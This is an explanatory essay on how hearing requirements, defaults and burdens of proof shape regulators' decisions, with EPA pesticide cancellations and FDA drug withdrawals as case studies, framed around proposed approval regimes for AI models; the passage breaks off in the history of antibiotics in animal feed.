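# How hearings, trials of evidence and rulemaking procedure shape what AI regulators do

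## What an approval regime is and which procedures it can use

In an approval regime, a firm must test a product, and a regulator uses the results to allow, restrict or refuse its release. In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a company's test results before deciding whether the company may sell a new drug. Dozens of national and regional regulators elsewhere do much the same. Pesticides and nuclear reactors also need a regulator's permission, under laws with their own tests and procedures. Since 2023, some legislators, companies and researchers have proposed similar regimes for the most capable AI models.

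Any law that creates an approval regime has to specify how the regulator reaches its decision. It might let officials read a file and announce an answer, or it might require them to publish a draft and take public comments, or to hold something close to a trial, with witnesses and cross-examination. These procedures differ greatly in time and expense, and a regulator that faces an expensive one may act late or seldom, or settle with the firm for less than the law would allow.

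### Testing joined to a veto

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines an approval regime more exactly. In such a regime, a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking some further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. The regulator can therefore both demand experiments and veto the step, and the paper argues that each power strengthens the other. Firms follow the testing rules closely because they cannot reach the market without the results. The regulator also tends to want more proof than the firm would, so firms test more than they otherwise would. Most of the expense comes from the experiments rather than the final decision.

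Many duties that people loosely call "licensing" lack one or both of these powers. A registration duty requires a firm to tell the government that it or its product exists. A disclosure duty requires the firm to hand over information. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, made developers of certain powerful models report test results, but they did not need an official to approve those results before release. An audit duty requires an outsider to check the firm's work, but the firm can usually keep selling its product regardless of what the auditor finds. The European Union's AI Act is closer to an approval regime because a firm must assess a high-risk system against set standards before deployment, though Carpenter and Ezell still treat that as a different way of controlling entry.

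American drug law itself began without a veto. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them once they were on sale. Review before sale arrived in the 1930s, and amendments in 1962 added a duty to prove that a drug works. The older powers survived alongside the new one. The FDA can still demand further studies after approval, change a label or take a drug off the market, so the same regulator may judge the same product twice, once before release and once after. (Whether frontier AI models meet the conditions that make all this workable for drugs is a separate matter, on which Carpenter and Ezell have doubts.)

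### Two meanings of "trial"

A clinical trial is an experiment that, when it goes well, produces facts nobody had before. In Phase I, researchers test for basic toxicity, usually in people who do not have the disease. In Phases II and III, they test for safety and effectiveness in patients with the disease.

In an American courtroom trial, opposing parties dispute claims and present evidence before a mostly passive judge (Harrington and Sheffner 2021, *Informal Administrative Adjudication*). Congress borrowed that model for federal agencies in 1946. Cross-examination may reveal a hidden assumption or a patient whom the researchers left out of the count, but it cannot add data to a small experiment.

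A regulator can require extensive experiments but few courtroom-style procedures. The FDA requires long clinical trials for new drugs, but Asimow (2023), in *Fair Procedure in Informal Adjudication*, classifies its decision to grant or deny approval as informal, meaning that no law requires the agency to hold an evidentiary hearing first. Asimow, a law professor, wrote the study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that examines how agencies work.

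### The ladder of procedures

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets the standard procedures for federal agencies, which Congress can add to or replace in any particular law. Binding decisions are either rules, which set general standards for the future, or adjudications, which settle the position of particular parties. Granting or withdrawing a licence is an adjudication. Permission to sell one drug is therefore an adjudication, even though, as Asimow points out, it affects the public at large.

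The lightest procedure is an informal decision on a file. A firm submits its material, staff examine it and an official decides. Other people have a say only where the agency or a specific law gives them one. The official may draw on outside research, staff inquiries and private conversations, since the usual bans on off-the-record contact generally do not apply. An agency that refuses an application must give prompt notice and briefly state its grounds. A court can set the decision aside if it finds it "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means that the agency ignored something important or could not rationally explain its decision. Asimow thinks court review of informal decisions is usually infeasible. His examples of such decisions range from a forest ranger allotting the last campsite to the approval of drugs and the chartering of banks.

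In a paper hearing, the parties exchange evidence and replies in writing, and witnesses appear only if a party shows a need for them. Asimow counts an all-written proceeding as a real evidentiary hearing if a neutral official decides it on the record alone. In the 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a similar procedure for orders requiring hazardous-waste sites to investigate or clean up leaks. Open Casebook's *Adjudication* reprints the 1989 appeals court opinion that describes it. A site operator could file evidence, speak at a hearing and bring technical advisers, but nobody could cross-examine witnesses. An agency lawyer who had not worked on the case asked the questions and recommended a decision. EPA kept trial-type hearings for orders that suspended a site's authority to operate or imposed penalties. Courts review a paper hearing like EPA's under the "arbitrary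 or capricious" test. If an agency holds a paper hearing under the formal provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), courts apply the stricter test for formal hearings.

Agencies make the vast majority of their rules through notice-and-comment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review* (2012). The agency publishes a proposal, anyone may comment, and the agency answers the significant points when it issues the final rule. It may rely on the comments, its own studies and its staff's expertise. Courts again ask whether the result is arbitrary or capricious, though they often read the agency's reasoning closely, which lawyers call "hard look" review.

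Sometimes Congress writes extra steps into a particular law, which produces hybrid rulemaking. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast give the example of the Clean Air Act in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989). The 1970 amendments left the new EPA with few procedural requirements, but in 1977 Congress made it keep a more elaborate written record and state more clearly what it intended and why. Other hybrid laws let members of the public speak at oral hearings or question witnesses. For court review, some hybrid laws keep the "arbitrary or capricious" test, while others make the agency show substantial evidence.

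The most demanding procedure is the formal hearing, which an agency can use for a rule or for a single case. Section 556 of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, sets out how it works. The agency's own members may preside, but usually the presiding official is an administrative law judge, who has unusual independence from the agency. The parties may present evidence and rebuttal, and may cross-examine witnesses as far as "a full and true disclosure of the facts" requires. The agency may decide only on the record, which consists of the transcript, the exhibits and the papers filed. Its order must rest on "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence", and a reviewing court checks the record for evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate.

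A few words in a statute determine which procedure applies. The Supreme Court held in the 1970s that an agency has to make rules by formal hearing only if the statute calls for a hearing "on the record" or uses equally clear language. In the waste-site case, the statute used the vaguer phrase "public hearing", and the judges let EPA decide what that meant. They relied on *Chevron*, a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, so an agency today can be less sure that a court will accept its reading of such a phrase.

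The ladder also makes the procedures look more separate than they are. Emily Bremer, in *The Rediscovered Stages of Agency Adjudication* (2022), argues that the drafters of the APA thought of informal and formal adjudication as stages of one process. An agency first investigates, inspects and confers, which resolves the vast majority of cases, and the rest go on to a hearing. The text of the Act supports her. Section 554 requires the agency to give parties a chance to offer a settlement, where time and the public interest permit, and to hold a hearing on whatever they cannot settle by consent. Even after a formal hearing has begun, the presiding official may call a settlement conference and require each side to send someone with authority to negotiate.

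### Default and burden of proof

Suppose a company is waiting for permission to sell a new insecticide when a laboratory study suggests that the insecticide causes tumours in mice. The regulator asks for more data, and the argument lasts two years. Nobody sprays the insecticide in that time, so the company loses sales and farmers go without a product that may turn out to be harmless.

Now suppose that the same study appears five years after release. The argument again lasts two years, and farmers spray throughout. The maker earns money for as long as the proceeding continues, and if the insecticide does cause cancer, every extra month does people more harm. The two cases have the same evidence and equally long disputes, but they differ in the default, meaning what happens to the product until the regulator decides.

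American law builds this default into many licences. Under section 558 of the APA, a licence for a continuing activity stays in force while the agency considers a timely application to renew it. Hazardous-waste law similarly let sites that existed in 1980 keep operating until EPA ruled on their permits. Before withdrawing a licence, an agency must usually give the holder written notice and a chance to put things right, although it may skip this if the holder acted wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires. In formal proceedings, an agency may take all its evidence in writing when it rules on an initial licence, provided that this harms no party, but the APA does not extend this option to withdrawals. The slower procedure therefore tends to apply to withdrawals, where delay keeps a suspect product on sale.

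A company has less reason to hurry its research once it has approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had promised to do further research after approval. Five years later, the makers had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments, though some of the studies were no doubt slow for good scientific reasons.

The burden of proof, which is separate from the default, determines who loses when the evidence is too thin to decide. Under section 556, the burden falls on the "proponent of a rule or order" unless another statute provides otherwise. A firm that wants its first licence is plainly the proponent. An agency that wants to take a licence away seems to be the proponent too. But a court opinion in the Environmental Law Reporter (1977) quotes the Senate committee's explanation that, while the party who starts a case must produce enough evidence to support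 it, anyone who wants a different result also has "a burden to maintain".

Pesticide law departs from the ordinary pattern. According to a note in the Environmental Law Reporter (1976), EPA consistently placed the burden of proof on those who defended a pesticide's registration, even when the product was already on sale, and the courts accepted this although the statute never stated it outright. In the example above, the maker would have to establish that the insecticide is safe, and EPA would not have to prove conclusively that it causes cancer in people. But the maker could keep selling it during the years before a decision, so the burden of proof would do little to help EPA in that time.

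The burden of proof also affects whose evidence counts. McCubbins and colleagues contrast drugs, which a firm had to prove safe before sale, with chemicals, which under the law in 1989 could be sold unless someone proved them dangerous. They argue that where the science is uncertain, this difference alone shifts influence between chemical companies and environmental groups.

### Three accounts of why procedure matters

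On one account, procedure reduces how much an agency can do. Each hearing takes staff, money and years, so an agency with a fixed budget will start fewer cases and drop more of them. Practitioners have made similar complaints for decades. In a Senate committee poll reported in 1977, about a thousand lawyers who practised before eight major federal commissions named "undue delay" more often than any other problem. The poll measured lawyers' frustration. Statistical studies of rulemaking give a better test of how many products an agency failed to restrict.

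McCubbins and colleagues noticed that such reports never addressed why Congress kept ignoring their advice to speed things up. Their answer, first put forward in 1987 in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, is that legislators use procedure to keep control of agencies. Suppose the House, the Senate and the President compromise on a new law, and the agency then shifts policy towards what the Senate originally wanted. The House and the President want to restore the bargain, but they need the Senate's vote, and the Senate prefers the new policy. (The model leaves out veto overrides.) Since lawmakers can't rely on punishing the agency afterwards, they do better to constrain it beforehand.

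Procedure gives lawmakers two ways to control an agency. They can set the burden of proof, the standard of review in court and the agency's research budget so that it depends on information from the groups they favour. McCubbins and colleagues call this stacking the deck. Lawmakers can also make the agency move slowly and in public, and on this account delay is partly the purpose of the procedure. An agency that must announce its plans, take comments and go through a hearing cannot present Congress with a finished decision, and groups that stand to lose have time to alert their representatives.

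The history of the Clean Air Act fits the theory reasonably well, but it was chosen to illustrate the theory. Woods, in *Regulation & Governance*, tested a related claim with a survey of state administrators and found the opposite of what the theory predicts. Administrators reported that elected officials had less influence over the content of rules where agencies had to carry out cost-benefit analysis or similar studies. The result does not refute the theory, because the survey measured perceptions and concerned required analyses rather than hearings, but it suggests that lawmakers who add a procedure to gain control may not get it.

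The older view among administrative lawyers is that procedure is a safeguard. People affected by a decision have a right to answer the case against them, and an official who has heard both sides makes fewer mistakes. A decision with a full record should also be more likely to survive a court challenge. Asimow gives the example of the US Department of Agriculture, which decides complaints of discrimination in its benefit programmes from documents and telephone interviews, without a hearing. In the 2022 fiscal year it issued 82 decisions on the merits, and only one favoured the person who complained. Asimow attributes this to the difficulty of proving discrimination from a file, because staff who help white applicants with their forms and leave Black applicants to manage alone create no document that records it. He suggests that cross-examining officials might work better. Weak complaints could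 also explain part of the figure, and he does not try to separate the two explanations. Still, courtroom-style hearings seem suited to questions like this one, about what particular people did and why. EPA reasoned similarly in 1978 when it chose formal hearings for cases that accused a firm of past violations.

McCubbins and colleagues accept that legislators care about efficiency and rights as well as control, and all three accounts can be true of the same statute. But they imply different effects from making hearings cheaper. If procedure is mainly a cost, agencies should issue more orders. If it is mainly a safeguard, they should make more errors and lose more often in court. If it serves political control, the effects should depend largely on which groups the new procedure allows to participate.

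### A choice between an order and an agreement

The expense of a hearing can change what a regulator does, as the following calculation with invented numbers shows. The numbers measure harm prevented. The regulator's expenses are in the same units because staff and money spent on one case could have prevented harm elsewhere.

A regulator wants to ban a product that is already on sale. A ban would prevent 100 units of harm. The maker will contest it, and the regulator thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, so pursuing the ban would prevent 70 units on average. The maker offers to give up the riskiest uses at once if the regulator drops the case. That agreement would prevent 45 units and cost almost nothing to conclude. The regulator should pursue the ban if the hearing costs less than the equivalent of 25 units.

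| Cost of the hearing | Expected value of the contested ban | Value of the agreement | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 45 | Ban |
| 25 | 45 | 45 | Equal |
| 40 | 30 | 45 | Agreement |
| 80 | −10 | 45 | Agreement |

The choice switches at a cost of 25, even though the danger of the product, the strength of the evidence and the maker's offer are the same in every row.

Part of the cost may come from the default. Suppose that in the third row 20 of the 40 units are harm that the product does while the hearing goes on. If the same dispute arose before release, that harm would disappear and the hearing would cost 20. A contested refusal would then be worth 50, which beats the agreement. (A fuller sum would also count what people lose while a useful product stays off the market.)

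A costly hearing can be worth the expense if it makes the decision harder to overturn, as it does on the safeguard account. If a fuller hearing raised the chance of winning from 70 to 90 percent, the regulator could spend up to 45 on it before the agreement became the better choice.

The maker can do the same calculation. When a hearing costs 40, the contested ban is worth only 30 to the regulator, so the maker can offer an agreement worth 31 instead of 45. When the hearing costs 80, the threat of a ban is hardly credible, and a token concession may be enough. A firm that expects to bring more products to the same regulator may offer more than this minimum because, as Carpenter and Ezell note, a good reputation with the agency can make later approvals quicker and more likely.

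## Pesticides: 1,000-day hearings and private agreements

Lawyers at EPA faced this choice between a laborious hearing and an easier agreement in the 1970s. A manufacturer could insist on a formal hearing before the agency cancelled its pesticide. Thomas McGarity, who worked in EPA's general counsel's office, later wrote that seven attorneys could not run more than two or three full hearings at once. He recalled that his superiors urged him to accommodate manufacturers, as did the pesticide office's staff, who wanted to save resources. Donald Hornstein quotes this recollection in *Regulating Pesticides*, a 1993 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), and adds that EPA staff told him similar things in 1992.

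### How EPA cancels a registration

EPA registers pesticides under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, and a registration is a licence to sell a pesticide for stated uses. The agency may cancel it if the pesticide's risks are unreasonable in light of its benefits, which for a farm chemical can include higher yields and cheaper food. According to EPA's guide to the procedure, the agency normally sends a draft notice of intent to cancel to the Department of Agriculture and a scientific advisory panel at least 60 days before publishing the notice with its reasons. The cancellation takes effect after 30 days unless someone requests a hearing.

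A manufacturer that wants a hearing gets a formal one before an administrative law judge, and growers and environmental groups may join as full parties. The loser can appeal to EPA's Environmental Appeals Board and then to a court. The pesticide's defenders have the burden of proof, but the registration stays active during this process.

EPA can stop sales sooner than a cancellation would by suspending the pesticide's registration. For an ordinary suspension, it must find an "imminent hazard", which courts have taken to mean that serious harm is substantially likely during the year or two a cancellation would take. The manufacturer can demand a separate, quicker hearing and may keep selling until it ends. An emergency suspension takes effect at once, with any hearing held afterwards. EPA's *Pesticides; Emergency Order Suspending the Registrations of All Pesticide Products* (2024) explains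 that this requires evidence that serious harm is likely even in the three or four months the quicker hearing would last.

### What the hearings cost

The best-known figure for the length of a cancellation hearing, an average of 1,000 days, appears in ACUS's *Procedures for Regulation of Pesticides* (1993), which urged Congress to replace these hearings. Hornstein took the figure from a 1977 Senate study, so it describes the handful of cases that EPA had brought by then. In 2024 EPA assumed, for planning purposes, that a cancellation hearing would need at least 18 months, a little over half as long, but nobody had measured this.

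Hornstein credits EPA's lawyers with success in the early cases, which concerned DDT, aldrin and dieldrin, heptachlor and chlordane, and mirex, but this slightly overstates their record. Judge Silberman recounts in *National Coalition Against the Misuse of Pesticides v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1989) that EPA won a suspension of most uses of chlordane, but the cancellation case dragged on until the agency settled in 1978 and let the manufacturers phase out the disputed uses over four years. The mirex case also ended in a settlement.

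These few cases took enormous effort and hardly reduced the rest of the agency's work. About 50,000 pesticide products were on the market, made from hundreds of active ingredients, and Congress had told EPA to re-examine all the older ones by 1976. By 1988 the agency had finished re-examining five ingredients.

Manufacturers had little reason to hurry, since they could keep selling in the meantime. EPA could suspend a product if its manufacturer missed a deadline for safety data, but it had to give 30 days' notice, and the manufacturer could then demand a limited hearing, which EPA had to hold within 75 days. After a suspension, a manufacturer that sent in the data got its registration back in full. Between August 1991 and February 1992, EPA issued 70 of these notices. In 53 cases, the manufacturer submitted the data before using up its procedural rights and faced no penalty for being late.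 ACUS observed that some firms were using the procedure to give themselves extensions.

Some of the delay had nothing to do with hearings. A single group of related ingredients could require 100 to 150 studies, and EPA judged that about half of the studies on its highest-priority pesticides were inadequate or needed additions. An internal review attributed this partly to poor guidance from the agency's case managers. The White House budget office also delayed a request for data on the fungicide chlorothalonil by eight months.

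Hornstein also doubts that Congress ever chose the formal hearing because it produced better decisions. In his account, manufacturers gained it in 1964 in exchange for giving up the right to register a product over the government's objection. In 1975 Congress added the requirement that EPA give the Department of Agriculture advance notice, in retaliation for EPA's early cancellation cases. Both episodes fit McCubbins and colleagues' theory that lawmakers use procedure to control agencies.

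### From Special Review to private talks

EPA first tried to avoid the hearings with a screening process set up in the 1970s and later called Special Review. In the original version, if an ingredient caused tumours in test animals, EPA presumed that it should not stay registered, and the manufacturer had to rebut the presumption with data. The agency published its position in stages, took public comments and consulted its scientific panel. Although there was no trial, the review of the fungicide captan took nine years, that of cadmium fungicides took ten, and that of a group of fungicides called EBDCs took more than twelve.

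Those figures suggest that courtroom procedure was not the only thing that made pesticide regulation slow. Hornstein argues that formal hearings were so burdensome that EPA had to make most of its real cancellation decisions in Special Review, which then became bureaucratic too. That is probably part of the explanation, but the review of the weedkiller amitrole was stuck for about four years on whether a chemical that causes cancer can have a safe dose. Scientists disagreed about this, and a different procedure might not have brought them any closer to agreement.

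After 1988, and at least until Hornstein's study, EPA opened no new Special Reviews and instead negotiated label changes privately with manufacturers. A pesticide's label states where and how people may use it, so new wording can rule out a method of spraying or require protective clothing. These talks could produce results quickly. In September 1989 a four-year-old boy in Michigan was hospitalized with mercury poisoning, most likely caused by a mildew-preventing ingredient in the paint on his family's house. By June 1990 virtually all paint manufacturers had agreed to stop using mercury in interior paint. A former head of EPA's review division said that regulatory action would have taken years.

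The paint manufacturers had other reasons to agree, though. The case was in the national news, and EPA was considering an emergency suspension and preparing for cancellation hearings. The amitrole talks came at the end of a review that began in 1984. In 1992 EPA proposed to close the review after the main manufacturer, Rhone-Poulenc, agreed to give up knapsack sprayers, sell its powder in water-soluble packets and add protective clothing instructions to the label.

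EPA's main legal threat in such talks is the ban on selling a pesticide whose label fails to protect health and the environment. The agency relied on this ban in 1984, when it wanted new restrictions on simazine, a weedkiller it suspected of contaminating groundwater. Most manufacturers accepted the new label or gave up their registrations. Ciba-Geigy, one of the manufacturers, sued for a formal hearing, but the parties settled before any court decided whether EPA could enforce a label change without a hearing.

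A new label also protects people only if manufacturers adopt it and users obey it. In 1986, EPA's tracking system suggested that firms were not meeting almost half of the requirements in 74 sets of interim standards. Some of those requirements concerned data rather than labels, so the figure is only a rough guide to what happened in the fields.

Critics of the talks worried more about who took part. EPA had already faced a scandal over private meetings with industry. In 1983 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the agency for deciding in private which pesticides to review. EPA settled the next year by agreeing to reopen its risk assessments of 13 major pesticides. Rules it adopted in 1985 required it to put summaries of private meetings with industry in a public file and to take comments before deciding against a Special Review.

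Those rules did not cover label negotiations, so when EPA moved its work there from Special Review, it also moved that work out of public view. A senior official in the pesticide office admitted in 1993 that the new process was not as open as he would like. ACUS thought the agency risked repeating the early 1980s, when concern about private decisions had "seriously undermined the agency's credibility" and slowed its work.

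Hornstein still defended private bargaining. He expected people to posture and speak less candidly in open talks, and he thought the sides were too far apart on pesticides to agree on much in public. He wanted EPA to announce the talks when they began, publish a summary when they ended and take comments before it approved the result.

### Who can object to a settlement

The mirex case shows how little an outsider can do once the manufacturer and the agency agree. EPA opened hearings on the insecticide in July 1973 and spent three years on them, producing a record of more than 13,000 pages. In 1976 the manufacturer, Allied Chemical, transferred its registrations to the Mississippi Authority for the Control of Fire Ants. Four months later the Authority offered to cancel them and phase out production, with the hearings suspended indefinitely. EPA asked everyone in the case to comment on the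 plan. Mirex users and the Department of Agriculture objected, but the head of EPA accepted the offer.

The users, who had taken an active part in the hearings, asked a federal appeals court to make EPA finish them. Judge Rubin (1979) refused in *McGill v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The statute lets anyone whom a cancellation would harm request a hearing, a right Congress added for farmers who depended on a minor use that the manufacturer did not think worth defending. Rubin concluded that Congress had not meant the right to apply when the registration holder gave up the product altogether, because any single customer could then force a long and expensive hearing after everyone else had settled.

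He acknowledged the weakness of this reasoning, writing that Congress had never considered the question and that there was a plausible argument for either side. He also pointed out that the users could apply for their own registrations and reuse the evidence, though they would still have needed someone to make the mirex.

Another appeals court followed *McGill* ten years later, when food processors in the Pacific Northwest tried to undo a settlement over the weedkiller dinoseb. The Justice Department's *Northwest Food Processors Association v. Reilly*, a 1990 brief to the Supreme Court, defended that result, arguing that a hearing would have no practical effect if no firm was willing to sell the product. EPA's guide now says that anybody may request a hearing, but that it cannot go ahead unless a registration holder acquiesces.

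Environmental groups seeking stricter action have had no more success. In 1987 EPA was preparing to cancel the remaining uses of chlordane, all against termites, when it reached a private settlement with the manufacturer, Velsicol. The company agreed to stop making and selling chlordane, and in return EPA let others sell and use their existing stocks, which it estimated at two months' supply. A coalition of environmental groups, which had already sued for an immediate ban, persuaded a trial court to forbid those sales and uses. The court held that EPA had considered only whether the settlement would lead to less chlordane use than a hearing would, when it should have considered whether using up the stocks was safe.

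Silberman reversed that decision on appeal. A suspension hearing would have taken about six months, and Velsicol could have kept selling during that time, so he thought an agreement to use up two months' supply was obviously reasonable. He added that manufacturers would contest every case if EPA could not offer them such terms.

The argument makes sense for one case at a time, but it makes a weak settlement look good when the hearing is slow. If the hearing had taken two months instead of six, the same agreement would not have reduced chlordane use at all, though it would still have spared EPA the risk of losing. Slow procedure therefore weakens the agency's position in the talks and lowers the standard by which a court will judge the result.

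### Two quicker withdrawals

EPA avoided the full procedure for the insecticide flubendiamide because of a condition it had attached when Bayer CropScience and Nichino America obtained their registrations. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, EPA read the condition as requiring the companies to cancel voluntarily within one week if it notified them that the product would cause unreasonable harm to the environment. EPA notified them, and the companies challenged its reading and asked for a hearing.

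A judge ruled for EPA on 1 June 2016, and the Environmental Appeals Board upheld the cancellation on 29 July. *EAB Upholds EPA Cancellation of Flubendiamide Registrations* (Campbell and Burchi, 2016) reports that the board held that EPA could use a separate section of the statute and did not have to give the companies the full cancellation process. The case has a 2016 docket number, so it took less than seven months from filing to final decision. But EPA can use this route only if it set the condition when it registered the pesticide, and it had registered most of the troublesome older pesticides decades earlier.

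The weedkiller DCPA, sold as Dacthal, was one of those older products, and removing it took far longer. In 2013 EPA asked the sole manufacturer, AMVAC, for several studies, including one on whether DCPA disturbs thyroid hormones in developing animals. By April 2022 AMVAC had submitted only a preliminary report on thyroid effects, and EPA gave notice that it would suspend the registration for missing data. ELR's case summary *In re AMVAC Chemical Corp* reports that a judge ordered the suspension that July without a hearing, and that AMVAC and a group of growers appealed.

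AMVAC delivered the thyroid study in August 2022, but the dispute over data went on for another year. According to EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Current Status of Dimethyl Tetrachloroterephthalate*, the agency suspended the ingredient used to manufacture the product in August 2023, then lifted the suspension in November after AMVAC submitted the rest of the data under a settlement. The suspension never covered the products farmers bought. As in the 1991 and 1992 cases, the firm got its registration back by complying late.

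The thyroid study found that DCPA disturbed hormone levels in fetal rats at 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day, while ten times that dose had no harmful effect on their mothers' thyroids. EPA estimated that some people who handled the product were absorbing up to 2.42 milligrams. A pregnant farmworker could be exposed without feeling ill, and her child might later have a lower IQ or poorer motor skills that nobody would connect to the weedkiller.

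EPA and AMVAC then negotiated for about a year. The company cancelled several products, offered to end use on golf courses and other turf, and proposed buffer zones around fields and limits on spraying. In April 2024 it told EPA that it had stopped selling its last product for farmers. EPA decided this was not enough, because growers could still lawfully use the stocks they had and AMVAC could start selling again at any time. The agency could not check whether AMVAC was keeping its word or force it to do so.

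On 6 August 2024, eleven years after the first request for data, EPA issued an emergency suspension that immediately banned all sale and use. It was the agency's first such order in almost 40 years. Thirteen days later AMVAC asked to cancel its remaining registrations. According to a statement that AgroPages carried, the company still questioned EPA's conclusions but had decided that cancellation was the best course. EPA announced the final cancellation on 22 October, eleven weeks after the suspension.

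Much the same thing had happened with dinoseb in 1986. EPA issued an emergency suspension along with its notice to cancel about 300 products, because studies linked dinoseb to birth defects and to sterility in men. Most of the registrations lapsed because nobody requested a hearing. Six manufacturers requested hearings on fewer than 40 products, but four withdrew and the other two settled. A long hearing protects a manufacturer's sales if the product is still on the market, but after a suspension it prolongs the loss of sales. These are only two cases, though, and in both the harm to unborn children was so serious that the firms might have given up without a suspension.

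Few pesticides will meet the test for an emergency order. A court later found even the dinoseb order arbitrary for certain crops in the Pacific Northwest. EPA's assistant administrator did not think the evidence against chlordane justified even an ordinary suspension. EPA would find it harder to suspend a pesticide that might cause cancer after twenty years of exposure than one that does harm within months, even though the first could be the worse danger overall.

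### The 1993 remedy

ACUS wanted Congress to replace the formal hearing in cancellation and suspension cases with a paper hearing. A party could call or cross-examine witnesses only if it showed that it would suffer prejudice otherwise. ACUS reasoned that these cases depend mostly on scientific data, which can be disputed well enough in writing. Hornstein agreed. He thought cross-examination usually shows how deeply two experts disagree but gives the judge no reason to prefer either.

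ACUS proposed fines for late or inadequate data. It also asked Congress to consider setting a date by which high-priority pesticides that still had serious data gaps would be automatically suspended. It recommended that EPA announce each private negotiation over a label and open a public "negotiation docket", where outsiders could comment during the talks. EPA would then publish any proposed label change with a summary of the negotiations and invite more comments.

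A simpler hearing had wide support. Trade associations for pesticide makers and food processors backed some version of it, and so did the Natural Resources Defense Council and the National Audubon Society. The pesticide makers, however, wanted to keep a right to question participants on the record, and a representative of the wood-preserving industry objected that his members would lose the chance to cross-examine EPA's scientists. The leading bill in Congress in 1993 would have replaced the formal hearing with a nine-step rulemaking process, which Hornstein thought was hardly an improvement.

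Congress did not adopt the paper hearing. EPA's guide, updated in October 2025, still describes an administrative trial with cross-examination. Hornstein also wanted a smaller change, which has partly happened. In 1993 EPA could not suspend a dangerous pesticide without starting a cancellation case at the same time. It can now issue an emergency order first and has 90 days to follow it with a notice of intent to cancel.

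Public involvement still depends largely on EPA's own practice. EPA says it typically asks the public about a pesticide's risks, benefits and possible restrictions before it begins a cancellation, although the statute does not require this. It invited comments on the voluntary cancellation of DCPA on 29 August 2024, ten days after AMVAC proposed the cancellation.

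## Ineffective drugs and farm antibiotics: two withdrawals at the US drug regulator

Drug makers have much the same protection as pesticide makers. Before the FDA withdraws its approval of a drug, it must give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and the company can normally keep selling the drug until the case is over. The agency has run two large campaigns under this kind of rule. The first began in the 1960s and removed older human drugs that nobody had shown to work. The Supreme Court allowed the agency to refuse a hearing to companies that had no proper clinical trials of their drugs. The second began in 1977, when the agency proposed to stop farmers from feeding penicillin and tetracyclines to healthy animals. It offered the manufacturers a hearing but never held one, and it dropped the proposal 34 years later.

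### Refusing a hearing on paper

In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked, including drugs already on sale, which the FDA had approved on evidence of safety alone. The proof had to come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Doctors' favourable impressions did not count, however many a company collected. In a controlled trial, researchers compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who take a dummy pill, another treatment or nothing, so that they do not credit the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

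The FDA now had to re-examine the drugs it had approved since 1938. It asked the National Academy of Sciences and its National Research Council to assess them, made its own findings, and notified companies whose drugs fell short. Those companies could then request a hearing. According to Heinzerling, in *Undue Process at the FDA*, a 2013 law review article, the agency could not review thousands of drug applications quickly if it also had to hold formal hearings on them. It had already had bad experiences with such hearings, including an eleven-year proceeding on the percentage of peanuts in peanut butter.

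In 1970 the FDA issued a rule listing what scientists considered essential to an adequate and well-controlled trial. A company that wanted a hearing had to produce a study that met these requirements. If the company plainly had no such study, the agency would withdraw approval without a hearing, much as a court can decide a lawsuit without a trial when the two sides do not dispute any fact that matters.

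The Supreme Court upheld this procedure in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), but with a limit. The D.C. Circuit's *Hess & Clark, Division of Rhodia, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (1974) explains that the FDA could refuse a hearing where its rule was precise and the company's study conclusively failed to meet it. A study with no comparison group, for example, would fail however well an expert defended it. Whether the comparison group resembled the treated patients closely enough is more a matter of judgment, so a company might still get a hearing about that. Hynson got a hearing because a divided Court decided that the evidence the FDA had rejected was good enough to justify one.

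By the mid-1980s the FDA had dealt with more than 3,000 products and found about 1,000 of them ineffective. Some makers would probably have given up old, unprofitable drugs under any procedure, but the 1970 rule made it harder for them to request a hearing just to keep selling a drug.

### The same shortcut for a safety question

The FDA soon tried to skip the hearing in a dispute over the safety of an animal drug, DES (diethylstilbestrol). This synthetic hormone helped cattle gain weight on less feed. Scientists had known for years that it could cause cancer, and the law allowed farmers to use it only while the government's approved test found no trace of it in meat. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture began using a different, apparently more sensitive test and found small residues in beef livers.

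In August 1972 the FDA withdrew approval for DES in feed without a hearing. It left DES pellets, which farmers implanted in the animals' ears, on the market while the government studied them. The next spring, a study with radioactive tracers found residues 120 days after implantation. The FDA then withdrew approval for the pellets, also without a hearing.

The pellet makers sued and won in January 1974. The FDA had warned them in June 1972 that it might act, but the tracer results came later, and the companies never had a chance to answer them. The D.C. Circuit held that an agency must show a company the facts it is relying on before it can act without a hearing. The judges also thought the FDA had not worked out what the residues meant for safety, or weighed the risk against the hormone's benefits for meat production. The FDA's own order said it had "no reason to believe" the pellets had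 created a public health hazard. The companies could keep selling the pellets while the agency started again.

That decision concerned the same section of the law that governs antibiotics in feed. The court warned that safety cases would not necessarily follow the same course as cases about whether a drug works. They might differ because officials can often tell from the file that a company has no controlled trial, while the two sides in a safety dispute may read the same studies differently. The FDA's rules still let it refuse a hearing on an animal drug if the company raises no "genuine and substantial issue of fact", but a company whose scientists disagree with the agency's can probably raise one.

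The FDA also could not easily use an emergency order, as EPA did with dinoseb and DCPA. Only the cabinet secretary above the FDA can suspend an animal drug immediately, and only if the drug poses an "imminent hazard" to people or animals.

### An offer of a hearing, 1977 to 2011

Farmers first gave antibiotics to their animals to treat infections, then noticed that the animals also grew faster. The FDA approved antibiotics in feed for growth in 1951 and for preventing disease in 1953. Heinzerling points out that it held no hearing for either approval. The head of the agency explained that he had drafted the orders "in collaboration with interested members of the affected industries".

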